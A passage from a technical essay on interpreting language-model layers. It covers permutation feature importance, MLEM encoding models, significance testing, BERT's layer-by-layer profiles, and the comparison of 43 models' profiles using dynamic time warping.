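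In the extreme case of two identical features, Du and colleagues point out that conditional permutation and refitting both give each feature an importance of zero, whatever its weight. In the earlier example, the features "is a question" and "begins with 'who'" were identical and together moved the layer vector by 3. If half the sentences are questions, ridge regression gives each feature half of the shift, and marginal permutation gives each an importance of 1.125. Shuffling both features with the same reordering gives the pair an importance of 4.5. The conditional importances of zero are correct in that neither feature adds anything to the other, but a reader who saw only those would miss the strongest effect in the data.

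Zhu and Apley propose a measure based on small changes to a feature near the observed data, which avoids both extrapolation and underestimation. For a linear model, a feature's importance under this measure is its squared weight times its variance. This is half the marginal permutation importance, so the measure adds little for a ridge regression without interactions. Most linguistic features, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, also can't change by small amounts.

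The disagreement is mostly about what the score is used for. Claiming that a layer represents tense beyond what verb frequency explains requires a conditional score, but a low conditional score doesn't show that the layer is insensitive to tense. Hooker and Mentch, who recommend conditional scores, say the most reliable check they know for this problem is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then refit. When two features overlap, I would report the marginal and conditional importance of each, along with the importance of the pair.

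### Shuffling sentences or shuffling distances

An MLEM predicts distances from differences between labels, so the researcher can either shuffle the labels among the sentences and recompute the differences, or shuffle the differences directly.

Suppose sentences A and B are in the present tense and C and D are in the past. The tense difference is 0 for two of the six pairs (A–B and C–D) and 1 for the other four. Shuffling the tense labels always leaves two sentences in each tense. Shuffling the differences can put the zeros on A–B and B–C, which would mean that B has the same tense as both A and C, but A and C have different tenses. Of the 15 ways to place two zeros among six pairs, 12 are contradictory in this way.

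For a score that sums errors over pairs, both methods give the same importance on average, because with either method each pair receives the difference of a randomly chosen pair. But how much the results vary from one shuffle to the next can differ greatly between the methods, and significance tests depend on that variation.

With 104 test sentences and a yes-or-no feature that divides them equally, the correlation between the feature differences and the layer's distances varies about as much when the labels are shuffled as when the differences are. If instead one sentence in ten has the rarer value, and half the variance of the distances comes from some sentences lying far from all the others, the correlation varies about four and a half times as much when the labels are shuffled. Shuffling the differences makes chance results look significant because it ignores that one unusual sentence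 affects 103 pairs, so the labels are the right thing to shuffle for a test.

Shuffling a feature without updating its interactions can also produce impossible predictions. In the earlier example, tense had a weight of 13, number had a weight of 5, and the off-diagonal entry was −4. If a program stores the interaction as a separate column and shuffles only the tense column, a pair that differs in both features may get a tense difference of 0 but keep an interaction of 1. The predicted squared distance is then $5 + 2(-4) = -3$, but a squared distance cannot be negative. Recomputing the interaction from the shuffled tense labels prevents this.

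### Importances from different papers are not interchangeable

The MLEM papers by Jalouzot and colleagues define importance in three ways:

| Version | What they shuffled | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT study, 2024 | the feature, by conditional permutation | $R^2$ |
| Short BERT paper, 2025 | the feature's values | Spearman |
| Comparison of 43 models, 2026 | the distance matrix of a feature or an interaction | Spearman |

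The wording in the 2026 paper is compatible with moving whole sentences or single entries.

The choice of score alone can change the results greatly. Return to the layer in which tense moves the vector by 3, number moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction, and nothing else varies. With all four sentence types equally common, every encoding model here predicts perfectly, and marginal permutation gives

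| Score | Importance of tense | Importance of number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ on layer vectors | 1.80 | 0.20 | 9 |
| $R^2$ on squared distances | 1.98 | 0.02 | 81 |
| Spearman on distances | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |

The $R^2$ on layer vectors reflects the variance each feature adds, which gives a ratio of 9 to 1 between tense and number. The $R^2$ on squared distances squares that ratio, so minor features appear to have almost no importance. Rank correlation depends only on whether a difference in tense outweighs a difference in number, so its ratio would be 4 whether tense moved the vector by 3 or by 30.

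A feature's importance may therefore span several orders of magnitude in one paper and a much smaller range in another, even when the language model is the same. Comparing values across studies requires recomputing them with the same score and the same kind of shuffle. Feature rankings are safer to compare, provided the features are nearly uncorrelated and the studies use the same kind of difference coding.

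### Repeats and significance tests

A feature's measured importance depends partly on the particular shuffle, so researchers average over several. More shuffles make the average more precise, but only for one fitted encoding model and one set of test sentences. A profile is meant to describe the layer, but a different sample of sentences would give different weights and importances.

For a regression on activations, the test by Chamma and colleagues accounts for variation among test sentences. It averages each sentence's rise in squared error over shuffles, then divides the mean of these rises by a measure of their spread. Comparing the result with a normal distribution gives a one-sided $p$-value. The printed algorithm divides by the standard deviation across sentences. To test a mean, this standard deviation must itself be divided by the square root of the number of sentences, because otherwise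 adding sentences would never make a real effect easier to detect. With token data, the rises should first be averaged within each sentence.

Fitting the encoding model on several different splits of the data also shows how much the importances depend on the training sentences. The splits share most of their sentences, so their results are more alike than independent results would be. Burk and colleagues' package includes a correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, which computes the variance of the average importance as

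$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

where $J$ is the number of splits and $s^2$ is the variance of the importance across them. For five splits of 80 to 20, this makes the standard error 1.5 times as large as the usual formula does. Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation of 25 random splits with 90 percent of the data for training.

In the comparison of 43 models, Jalouzot and colleagues average feature importances over five folds and show the standard deviation across folds as error bars. These bars help show which differences are large relative to the variation between folds, but they are not confidence intervals.

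The per-row test doesn't work for an MLEM, whose rows are pairs that share sentences. A permutation test can replace it. The researcher shuffles the feature's labels among the sentences, fits the MLEM again, computes the feature's importance, and repeats this $B$ times to see what importances arise by chance. If $k$ of them are at least as large as the real importance, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

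If the feature is correlated with others, the shuffle should also be conditional here. Otherwise the test compares the real data with data without that correlation, and it can reject the null hypothesis for that reason alone.

### Many features and many layers

Testing nine features in each of 12 layers takes 108 tests. At the cut-off of $p < 0.01$ that Jalouzot and colleagues used for their BERT profiles, about one test would be significant by chance if no feature had any effect. At a cut-off of 0.05, about five would be.

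Burk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correction for multiple tests. The Holm method limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/108, the next with 0.05/107, and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value that exceeds its threshold. The smallest can be at most 0.05/108, or about 0.00046, so a permutation test needs at least 2,159 shuffles to reach it.

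The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which is usually enough for exploration. It sorts the $p$-values, finds the largest rank $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $0.05r/108$, and counts all results up to that rank as significant. The method's guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and neighbouring layers are strongly dependent because each layer updates the vectors from the previous one. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but its thresholds for 108 tests are about five times stricter. Holm's method is also valid under any dependence.

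None of these corrections tests a change between layers. Subject person can be significant in layer 7 but not in layer 6 even when its importance is nearly equal in both. Testing the change requires computing the difference in importance between the layers for each resampled set of sentences and checking whether the range of differences excludes zero.

### Why the importances don't add up

Like leave-out contributions, permutation importances are not shares of the encoding model's total fit. Add noise with a variance of 0.2 to the example of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and compare a correlation of 0.9 with one of −0.9:

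| | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ with both features | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Marginal importance of each | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Conditional importance of each | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Refit importance of each | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

With the positive correlation, the conditional importances add up to 0.19, a fifth of the fit. With the negative correlation, shuffling one feature stops the two from cancelling, which makes the predictions far worse than always predicting the average. The marginal importances therefore add up to 20 times the fit.

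Independent features don't completely solve the problem. Their marginal importances in $R^2$ add up to twice the fit of an additive model, because shuffling doubles each one. Interactions also count more than once, since shuffling either feature involved destroys them.

Du and colleagues describe ways to make the features' importance scores sum to the total. They first convert the features into independent components, then assign the components' importance back to the features. For linear regression with normally distributed features, their method gives the same result as an older way of dividing $R^2$ into shares that sum to the whole. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 and equal weights, each gets half of the explained variance.

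But if only $X_1$ has an effect, the same division assigns 40.5 percent of the explained variance to $X_2$. Du and colleagues intend this, because $X_2$ carries much of the same information as $X_1$, and they warn against using such scores to decide which features are needed. Zhu and Apley reject requiring importances to add up to a total. When two features with equal weights have a strong negative correlation, the explained variance is small, and dividing it between them would make both look unimportant even though the prediction depends fully on each.

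## Reading one model's profile layer by layer

Measuring every feature's importance in every layer produces a table with one row per feature and one column per layer. Each column is a layer profile, and each row is a *depth profile*, which traces one feature's importance from the first layer to the last. The original example is the 2024 study of BERT by Jalouzot and colleagues. BERT is an old model with only about 110 million parameters, so its profiles are a poor guide to current models. They are still worth studying because later work builds on them and the same mistakes in reading a profile are possible with any model.

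### BERT's depth profiles

The study fitted one diagonal MLEM to the CLS vectors of each layer. These are the main results, including those on relative clauses that Jalouzot and colleagues reported again in their short 2025 paper:

| Sentences | Feature | Importance across the 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Clause type | highest throughout |
| Short | Subject type | second to clause type |
| Short | Tense | higher in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 5 |
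| Short | Subject person | significant only from layer 7 onward |
| Relative clauses | Subject number | high throughout |
| Relative clauses | Attachment site | negligible in the early layers, then a rise of about three orders of magnitude at layer 5 |

Attachment site has a similar profile in the agreement dataset. The result also fits earlier research on BERT. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers.

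A thousandfold rise in importance can come from a much smaller change in the layer vectors. The 2024 study scores $R^2$ on squared distances, so a feature's importance grows with the fourth power of the shift it causes. If the spread of the squared distances stays the same, making the shift 5.6 times as long raises the importance about a thousandfold. The charts also use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 looks as steep as one from 0.001 to 1.

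The chart shows only significant importances, so the curve for subject person begins abruptly at layer 7 even if the importance grew gradually.

### Retrained and untrained copies

A language model starts training with random weights and receives its training text in random order. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT that differ only in these two respects. Jalouzot and colleagues repeated the short-sentence analysis on all 25. Clause type was the most important feature in every copy, followed by subject type, tense and subject person, so this order is not an accident of one training run.

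Their chart for the 25 copies shows the average profile with a 95 percent confidence interval. That interval is only about a fifth as wide as the range that contains 95 percent of the individual copies, so the copies can differ considerably even when the interval is narrow. Sellam and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples both the copies and the test examples, so that the estimate of uncertainty covers both. Their proof applies to scores that average over separate examples. An MLEM is scored on pairs of sentences, so applying the bootstrap to it relies on their conjecture that the method works more widely.

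Retraining can't reveal a problem with the sentences, because all 25 copies process the same questions and the confound between clause type and question words affects every copy.

Jalouzot and colleagues also analyzed an untrained BERT with the random initial weights of one of the 25 copies. Its importances stayed largely constant from layer to layer. They can be nonzero because even a random network receives different input vectors for different words and mixes them into the CLS vector. Lampinen and colleagues could decode the easy feature from the penultimate layer of small, untrained networks with at least 98 percent accuracy.

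The flat profiles are good evidence that the changes with depth come from training and not from the architecture alone. But they come from a single random network, and repeating the analysis on more random networks would take little compute. The MultiBERTs release also includes 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five models, so a researcher could trace when the peak for tense appears during training.

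### Nested clusters

Jalouzot and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to see what the importances look like in the layer itself. This method plots the sentences in two dimensions so that the distances between points match the distances between layer vectors as closely as possible. In layer 11, the short sentences form separate groups for questions and statements, and each group divides by subject type, then by tense. In layer 7, the relative-clause sentences divide by subject number, then by attachment site, then by verb. This nesting first appears at layer 5, where attachment site becomes important.

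Nested clusters mostly arise because some features shift the layer vector further than others. Suppose clause type, subject type and tense shift it by 6, 3 and 1 in perpendicular directions, and nothing else varies. The squared distance between two statements is then at most 3² + 1² = 10, while the squared distance between a statement and a question is at least 6² = 36. Among the statements, the squared distance is at most 1 if the subject types match and at least 9 if they differ. The sentences therefore cluster by clause type, and within each of those clusters by subject type. If all three shifts had a length of 3, the eight combinations would be the corners of a cube, and no feature would separate the sentences more than another.

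The plots are therefore a useful check on the ranking, but they aren't evidence that BERT represents tense "inside" clause type. If it did, the tense shift would differ in length or direction between questions and statements. A diagonal MLEM leaves out this kind of interaction.

A two-dimensional plot can also hide features. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted their network's layer vectors along the two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two groups defined by the easy feature, with no clear trace of the hard feature, which the network had learned equally well.

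### Units that specialize

To find out which features individual units respond to, Jalouzot and colleagues used the separate MLEMs that they had fitted to BERT's 9,216 units on the short sentences:

1. Compute the importance of all nine features for each unit.
2. Divide each unit's importances by its $R^2$, so that well-predicted and poorly predicted units become comparable.
3. Within each layer, group units with similar profiles using K-means, which assigns each unit to the nearest of $K$ average profiles.
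4. Choose $K$ by the silhouette score, which compares a unit's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group.

The 2024 study reports these clusters:

| Layers | Clusters of units |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | clause type; subject type |
| 4 | clause type; subject type; subject animacy |
| 5 | clause type; subject type; subject animacy; tense; a mixed group |
| 6–12 | clause type; a mixed group |

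The 2025 paper reports six clusters in layer 5, none of them labelled as mixed:

| Main feature | Units in the cluster | Units dominated by that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clause type | 258 | 258 |
| Tense | 136 | 130 |
| Subject type | 127 | 99 |
| Verb frequency | 126 | 71 |
| Subject animacy | 101 | 95 |
| Subject gender | 20 | 11 |

The two texts also differ on the other layers. According to the 2025 abstract, distinct groups of units specialize in single features "in all layers", but the paper shows only layer 5. The 2024 study found no such separation in the later layers. Between the two versions, Jalouzot and colleagues switched from conditional permutation scored by $R^2$ to plain shuffling scored by rank correlation. This might explain the difference, but neither text discusses it. The claim about all layers needs more evidence, while the finding for layer 5 is more secure because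 clause type, subject type, animacy and tense have their own clusters in both versions.

Even in layer 5, the clusters may make the units look more specialized than they are. After dividing by $R^2$, a unit with a clause-type importance of 0.009 and an $R^2$ of 0.01 has the same value for that feature, 0.9, as a unit with an importance of 0.45 and an $R^2$ of 0.5. A cluster of 258 units may therefore include many that barely respond to any listed feature.

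In the 2024 study, the main feature of each specialized cluster is about ten times as important as any other feature. Importance grows with the fourth power of a feature's effect on a unit, so a unit reaches that ratio if clause type moves it 1.8 times as much as tense does.

Units with no special role can pass this test too. Suppose a layer has only two features, with perpendicular shifts of 3 and 1, and each unit is a random direction in the layer. One feature would still be at least ten times as important as the other in about 78 percent of the units. Such dominance is rarer with nine features, but a control is still necessary. The researcher can rotate the layer vectors at random, which preserves every distance but mixes the units, and repeat the clustering. Clusters are evidence of specialized units only if they are cleaner in the original units than in the rotated ones.

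*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in the CLS vectors of BERT's last layer. For each chosen unit, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that activated it most. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with dates. Across four collections, the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns. Recognizable patterns appeared in 82 percent of the sets of sentences for random directions and 80 percent of those for single units. A unit that responds to tense in two- and three-word sentences may respond to something else in longer ones, so the clusters need testing on other datasets.

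A unit can also carry information about features other than its main one. Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy feature usually explained more of a unit's activity than the hard feature did, even in units that carried information about the hard one. Labelling those units by their main feature would miss the hard feature.

### Decoding probes at the ceiling

Jalouzot and colleagues also trained linear decoding probes on the same layers. The probes recovered each of the top features almost perfectly from every layer, whereas the features' importances rise and fall across layers. In the 2025 paper, the researchers treat this contrast as a sign that decoding risks false positives, and in both versions they present it as an advantage of MLEMs.

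The layer does contain information about tense, so the high probe scores are not false positives. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen past-tense sentence a higher value than a randomly chosen present-tense one. It reaches 1 as soon as the two groups no longer overlap, and moving them further apart can't raise it. A perfect score doesn't show that tense is prominent in the layer or that the model uses it.

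The generated sentences also make decoding easy. The short ones have two or three words from a small vocabulary, so recognizing the words is enough to recover most features. Attachment site depends on word order, but in the example sentences "who" is always the third word of a center-embedded sentence and the sixth word of a peripheral one. A probe could therefore recover attachment site from BERT's position vectors in an early layer, before BERT has done any grammatical analysis.

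The encoding model can't separate attachment site from the position of "who" either, because the two are identical in these sentences, so the rise at layer 5 could partly reflect position. *A Primer in BERTology* reports that the lower layers probably contain the most information about word order, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

On natural sentences, probes find differences between layers. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, averaged BERT's token vectors and tried to recover several properties of each sentence. Accuracy for the exact sentence length fell from 91 percent in the first layer to 44 percent in the last. Probes detected swapped neighboring words well only in the upper half of the layers. Accuracy for tense stayed above 82 percent in every layer. This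 is compatible with the importance of tense peaking at layer 5, because tense can be recoverable from every layer and still account for more of the distances in some layers than in others.

Description length can reveal differences between layers that accuracy misses. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure it as the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the layer vectors, including the bits needed to describe the classifier. They probed two layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model, for part of speech. Accuracy was almost equal, at 97.5 and 97.3 percent, but sending the labels took 85 kilobits with the first layer and 103 with the second. The labels were harder to extract from the second layer, although a probe with enough data did about as well with either layer.

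Researchers can also use probes to study the order in which BERT builds a sentence's structure. *Derivational Probing* (2025) finds that small units such as subject noun phrases emerge in the lower layers, and higher layers gradually integrate them into the structure around the main verb.

The evidence doesn't support replacing probes with profiles. Shen and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Jalouzot and colleagues are more careful on this point in their later comparison of 43 models than in their BERT papers. They say there that a high decoding score shows that information is available, but not that the feature organizes the layer.

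### A share can rise when the feature hasn't changed

Jalouzot and colleagues take the profiles as a sign that BERT begins computations on tense at layer 5 and on subject person at layer 7. A rise in a feature's importance is weaker evidence than this conclusion needs, because importance is relative to everything else that varies in the layer.

Suppose half the sentences are in the past tense, and tense shifts the layer vector by 4 in two different layers. Tense then contributes a quarter of its squared shift, or 4, to the total variance of each layer. Only the rest of the variation differs:

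| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length from tense | 4 | 4 |
| Squared length from everything else | 96 | 12 |
| Total variance | 100 | 16 |
| Share due to tense | 4% | 25% |

The share rises from 4 to 25 percent because the later layer has lost other variation, such as differences between individual words, even though nothing about tense has changed. An MLEM exaggerates this rise. If the remaining variation is Gaussian noise spread evenly over 50 directions, tense explains about 4 percent of the variance in squared distances in the earlier layer and about 63 percent in the later one.

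A fall in importance can also mislead. If the tense shift grew from 4 to 6 while the total variance rose from 16 to 100, the layer would separate the tenses more widely, but the share of variance due to tense would drop from 25 to 9 percent. The decline in the importance of tense after layer 5 therefore doesn't show that BERT discards information about tense.

Reporting each feature's shift length and the layer's total variance alongside the importances reveals these cases. For the 2024 study, this requires first undoing the rescaling of each layer's distances. Absolute lengths can also mislead, because doubling every vector in a layer would quadruple every squared length without changing any of the shares.

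The encoding model's overall fit belongs in the same table. In the comparison of 43 models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was about 0.2 in the first and last layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle. In many of these models, the importance of relative clause type and attachment site also peaked in the middle layers. Part of that peak may occur because the middle layers have less variation that the feature list doesn't cover.

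Even a shift that really grows doesn't show where the model computes tense. The CLS token has no tense of its own, so it must get that information from other tokens, mainly the verb. Mohebbi and colleagues found that verb endings such as "-ed" and "-s" contributed strongly to their tense probe in all layers. The peak at layer 5 may therefore be where BERT copies tense into the CLS vector from a verb token that carried it from the start. To tell copying from computing, a researcher has to change the vectors of particular tokens and observe the effects downstream.

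## Comparing profiles across models

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 768 units, and Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has 36 layers of 2,560. Neither the units nor the layers of one model correspond naturally to those of the other. Profiles of individual layers can still be compared, because every profile lists the importances of the same linguistic features, however wide the layer is. Comparing whole models also requires a way to match up their layers.

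Jalouzot and colleagues did this for 43 models in the 2026 version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, using the relative-clause sentences and the MLEM with interactions:

| Family | Architecture | Models | Parameters (billions) | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | transformer | 4 | 0.1–1.5 | 2019 | about 10 billion |
| OPT | transformer | 5 | 0.1–13 | 2022 | 180 billion |
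| Pythia | transformer | 5 | 0.4–12 | 2023 | 207 billion |
| Mamba | state-space | 5 | 0.1–2.8 | 2023 | 300 billion |
| Mamba-2 | state-space | 5 | 0.1–2.7 | 2024 | 300 billion |
| Llama 3 | transformer | 3 | 1–8 | 2024 | about 9–15 trillion |
| OLMo 2 | transformer | 3 | 1–13 | 2024–25 | 4–5 trillion |
| RWKV-7 | recurrent | 5 | 0.2–7.2 | 2025 | 1.6–5.6 trillion |
| Qwen3 | transformer | 5 | 0.6–14 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
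| Ministral 3 | transformer | 3 | 3–14 | 2025 | 1–3 trillion |

A transformer attends to every earlier token, whereas state-space models and recurrent networks keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens and update it with each new one.

The comparison has three steps:

1. Compute a profile for every layer of every model.
2. For each of the 903 pairs of models, reduce the two sequences of profiles to a single distance by *dynamic time warping* (DTW).
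3. Fit a second MLEM that treats models as the items instead of sentences. It predicts the distances from step 2 from differences in release date, family, size and architecture class. Shuffling each property then gives its importance.

### Lining up the layers

The obvious way to pair layers is by relative depth, matching the halfway layer of one model with the halfway layer of the other. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found that this roughly works. For each layer of 24 models, they recorded each text's ten nearest neighbors among 2,048 web texts. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more of these neighbors than other layers did. But the correspondence was uneven. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B matched those of Mistral-7B almost one to one, while long runs of Llama's middle layers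 matched only a few of Mistral's.

DTW allows for this unevenness. Speech researchers developed it around 1970 to compare recordings of words spoken at different speeds. It stretches a sequence by matching one of its items to several in the other. In the default form that Giorgino (2009), in *Computing and Visualizing Dynamic Time Warping Alignments in R*, describes, the first layers must match each other, the last layers must match each other, no layer may go unmatched, and the order never reverses. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the profile of layer $i$ in one model and that of layer $j$ in the other, the cheapest alignment up to that point costs

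$$g_{ij} = \min\left(g_{i-1,j-1} + 2d_{ij},\;\; g_{i,j-1} + d_{ij},\;\; g_{i-1,j} + d_{ij}\right)$$

The accumulated distance at the two last layers is the total distance. Dividing it by the two models' combined number of layers gives a normalized distance. The documentation of dtw-python, the package used for the 43 models, describes this as an average per step.

Take a single feature whose importance peaks halfway through model A and five sixths of the way through model B:

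| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Pairing layers by relative depth matches each peak with a low value, giving a normalized distance of 0.18. DTW matches layer 1 of A with layers 1 to 4 of B, then the two peaks with each other, then the last two layers of A with the last layer of B. The only remaining difference is 0.1, between the peaks. This difference counts double because that step advances in both models, so the normalized distance is 0.2/10 = 0.02.

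If both peaks had been 0.5, the distance would have been zero. Stretching carries no penalty, as Giorgino points out, so the distance doesn't measure how late a feature peaks. To account for this, one can also report the alignment or restrict it to a band around equal relative depth. The distance does reflect differences in the order of peaks, because all the features of a layer move together. If attachment site peaks before relative clause type in one model and after it in the other, no alignment can match both peaks.

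DTW also picks the best of many alignments, which makes even unrelated models look more alike than they would under a fixed pairing of layers. A simple baseline is to shuffle the feature names in one model, using the same shuffle for every layer, and align again.

### Which models have similar profiles

Release date and family were the most important properties in the second MLEM. Architecture class contributed little, and Jalouzot and colleagues conclude that scale isn't the main influence either.

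Jalouzot and colleagues treat the date as a stand-in for the general development of language models, not as a cause in itself. Many things changed at once during that development. The number of training tokens grew about 3,600-fold between GPT-2 and Qwen3. Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3 are also distilled, meaning that they learned partly from the outputs of larger models. Family is an equally broad label, since models in a family usually share training data, a tokenizer and many design details.

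The evidence for the finding on architecture is weaker than the count of 43 models suggests. All models in a family share an architecture class, so the comparison is effectively between seven families of transformers, two of state-space models and one of recurrent networks. Both state-space families also come from the same two researchers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao. There are only 360 ways to distribute the ten architecture labels among the families, so a permutation test that assigns labels to whole families could detect only a large effect.

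Treating all 903 distances as independent would hide this. Wolfram and Schein had the same problem with their layer-by-layer similarities. A *t*-test that assumed independent entries gave *p*-values of at most 0.0000008. When they resampled blocks of neighboring layers, the largest *p*-value was 0.005, still significant but about 6,000 times larger.

Jalouzot and colleagues also left out five models, and some of these exclusions could affect the ranking of properties. They dropped the three smallest Pythia models because the fits stayed near the floor and didn't reliably recover the two relative-clause features. Those are models in which size may have made a large difference, so omitting them could make size look less important. They dropped Pythia-2.8B because its profiles were out of line with those of its neighbors in the family, and they suspect a corrupted checkpoint. That may well be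 right, but removing a model for not resembling its family makes families look more uniform. Fitting the second MLEM with and without these four models would show whether it matters. (The fifth, OPT-350M, has layers of unequal width.)

The second MLEM also omits width and vocabulary size, because both overlap too much with family and parameter count. But width could influence the profiles directly. As the earlier calculation for tense showed, a feature with a fixed share of a layer's variance explains more of the variation in squared distances when the remaining variance is spread over more directions. If wider models spread their variance over more directions, their importances will tend to be higher for that reason alone, and the second MLEM would attribute the effect to family or size.

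Researchers can avoid these overlaps by training models for the purpose, as Caucheteux and King (2022) did in a neuroscience study, *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*. They trained 36 transformers on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia, systematically varying the depth, width, number of attention heads and training task, and saved each model at about 100 points during training. They then measured how well each layer predicted the brain activity of 102 people reading sentences. To find which model properties mattered, they trained a random forest to predict these scores from the properties, then shuffled one property at a time. The most important was how accurately the model predicted words. Shuffling it lowered the correlation between predicted and actual scores by 0.56 for fMRI.

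Every model in Caucheteux and King's design had the same training text and vocabulary, so neither could explain the differences between models. Among the 43 released models, both vary, along with nearly everything else. The same design would also work for comparing profiles, but it would require using small models.

### Do the last layers return to the first?

Jalouzot and colleagues also plotted the profiles of all layers of all models in one space, along the directions in which the profiles vary most. Models of the same family trace similar paths through this space. For many families the path is a loop, with the last layers close to the first. They propose that this happens because a model has to turn its layer vectors back into tokens to predict the next one. The loops appear even in models that use separate tables of vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them.

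There is a duller explanation. As mentioned earlier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances is only about 0.2 in the first and last layers, against 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4 percent of the variance in the ranks, so a profile of such a layer describes very little of it. And shuffling a feature can hardly cost more accuracy than there was to begin with, so all the importances at both ends have to be small. Small profiles lie close together whatever they contain:

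| | Relative clause type | Attachment site | Subject number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle layer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Last layer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

In this made-up case, the first and middle layers have the same leading feature, and the last layer has a different one. Yet the first layer is closer to the last layer (Euclidean distance 0.18) than to the middle layer (0.46).

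Comparing the raw distances between sentences with RSA gives some support to the more mundane explanation, because it doesn't clearly show a loop, even in GPT-2, which uses the same table of vectors for input and output. A measure that ignores the overall size of a profile would be a better test. The early version of the study, on BERT, GPT-2 and Mamba, used such a measure, a weighted Kendall correlation, which compares how two layers rank the features and gives more weight to the top ranks.

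### A Pythia layer, a Mamba layer and a Qwen3 layer

To find out what makes particular layers alike, Jalouzot and colleagues divided every model into eighths by depth and kept one layer from each eighth. For each of these layers, they found the closest and farthest profiles among the layers from other model families in the same eighth.

The profile of layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B is closest to that of layer 21 of Mamba-790M and farthest from that of layer 16 of Qwen3-4B. All three layers are about 44 percent of the way through their models. Relative clause type is the most important feature in the Pythia and Mamba layers, and sentences cluster by it in two-dimensional plots. In the Qwen3 layer, it has little importance and the clusters are faint. Pythia and Qwen3 are both transformers and are closer to each other in size than Pythia and Mamba are, so neither architecture nor size explains the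 resemblance between the Pythia and Mamba layers.

Training data might shape profiles more than architecture does. According to *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, Pythia and Mamba had the same tokenizer, dataset and training length of 300 billion tokens. (The Pythia versions in this comparison were trained for about one and a half passes over a deduplicated copy of the dataset, which has 207 billion tokens.) Qwen3 was trained on 120 times as much text, in many languages. The example fits the idea that data matter more, but it could equally reflect other differences between models from 2023 and 2025.

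This example is also extreme because of how it was selected. Of 38 candidates, the Mamba layer is the closest and the Qwen3 layer is the farthest, and the pair comes from a search over 344 layers. The example shows that a transformer layer can have a profile more like a state-space layer's than like another transformer's, but estimating how often that happens requires averages over all pairs.

In a second example from the same search, layer 8 of Pythia-1.4B resembles layer 14 of Mamba2-780M, and layer 11 of Qwen3-4B is again the farthest. The difference this time is in the importance of the verb, which is moderate in the Pythia and Mamba-2 layers and much higher in the Qwen3 layer. The dataset contains only two verbs, "see" and "like", so it can't show whether Qwen3-4B separates verbs in general or just this pair.

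The early version of the study shows how much the comparison between models can depend on the material. It analyzed single words in context, with features such as part of speech and word position. Part of speech was the most important feature throughout BERT and GPT-2, but only in the first and last layers of Mamba. The importance of word position rose sharply from about layer 10 of Mamba. Architecture looked important in these results, but one model per architecture is too few to establish that it is. A single syntactic dataset is also too little evidence to conclude that architecture doesn't matter.

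### What plain RSA adds

RSA can compare two layers without a feature list. In the early version, layer similarities computed with RSA and with profiles had a rank correlation of 0.69. The two methods mostly agree, but profiles also show which features are behind a similarity. In the 2026 version, Jalouzot and colleagues ran RSA only on GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, which are all transformer families, so they did not test whether the raw distances would also place Mamba near Pythia.

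RSA can also reveal that two layers with similar profiles are very different. Suppose two layers have identical profiles, and in both the features predict the distances with a correlation of 0.2. If the rest of the variation is unrelated, the correlation between the two layers' distances is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the features instead predict the distances with a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.36. Reporting the RSA score next to the profile distance makes such differences visible.

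### Are models converging?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even across architectures and between text and images. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Most of the evidence is geometric, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

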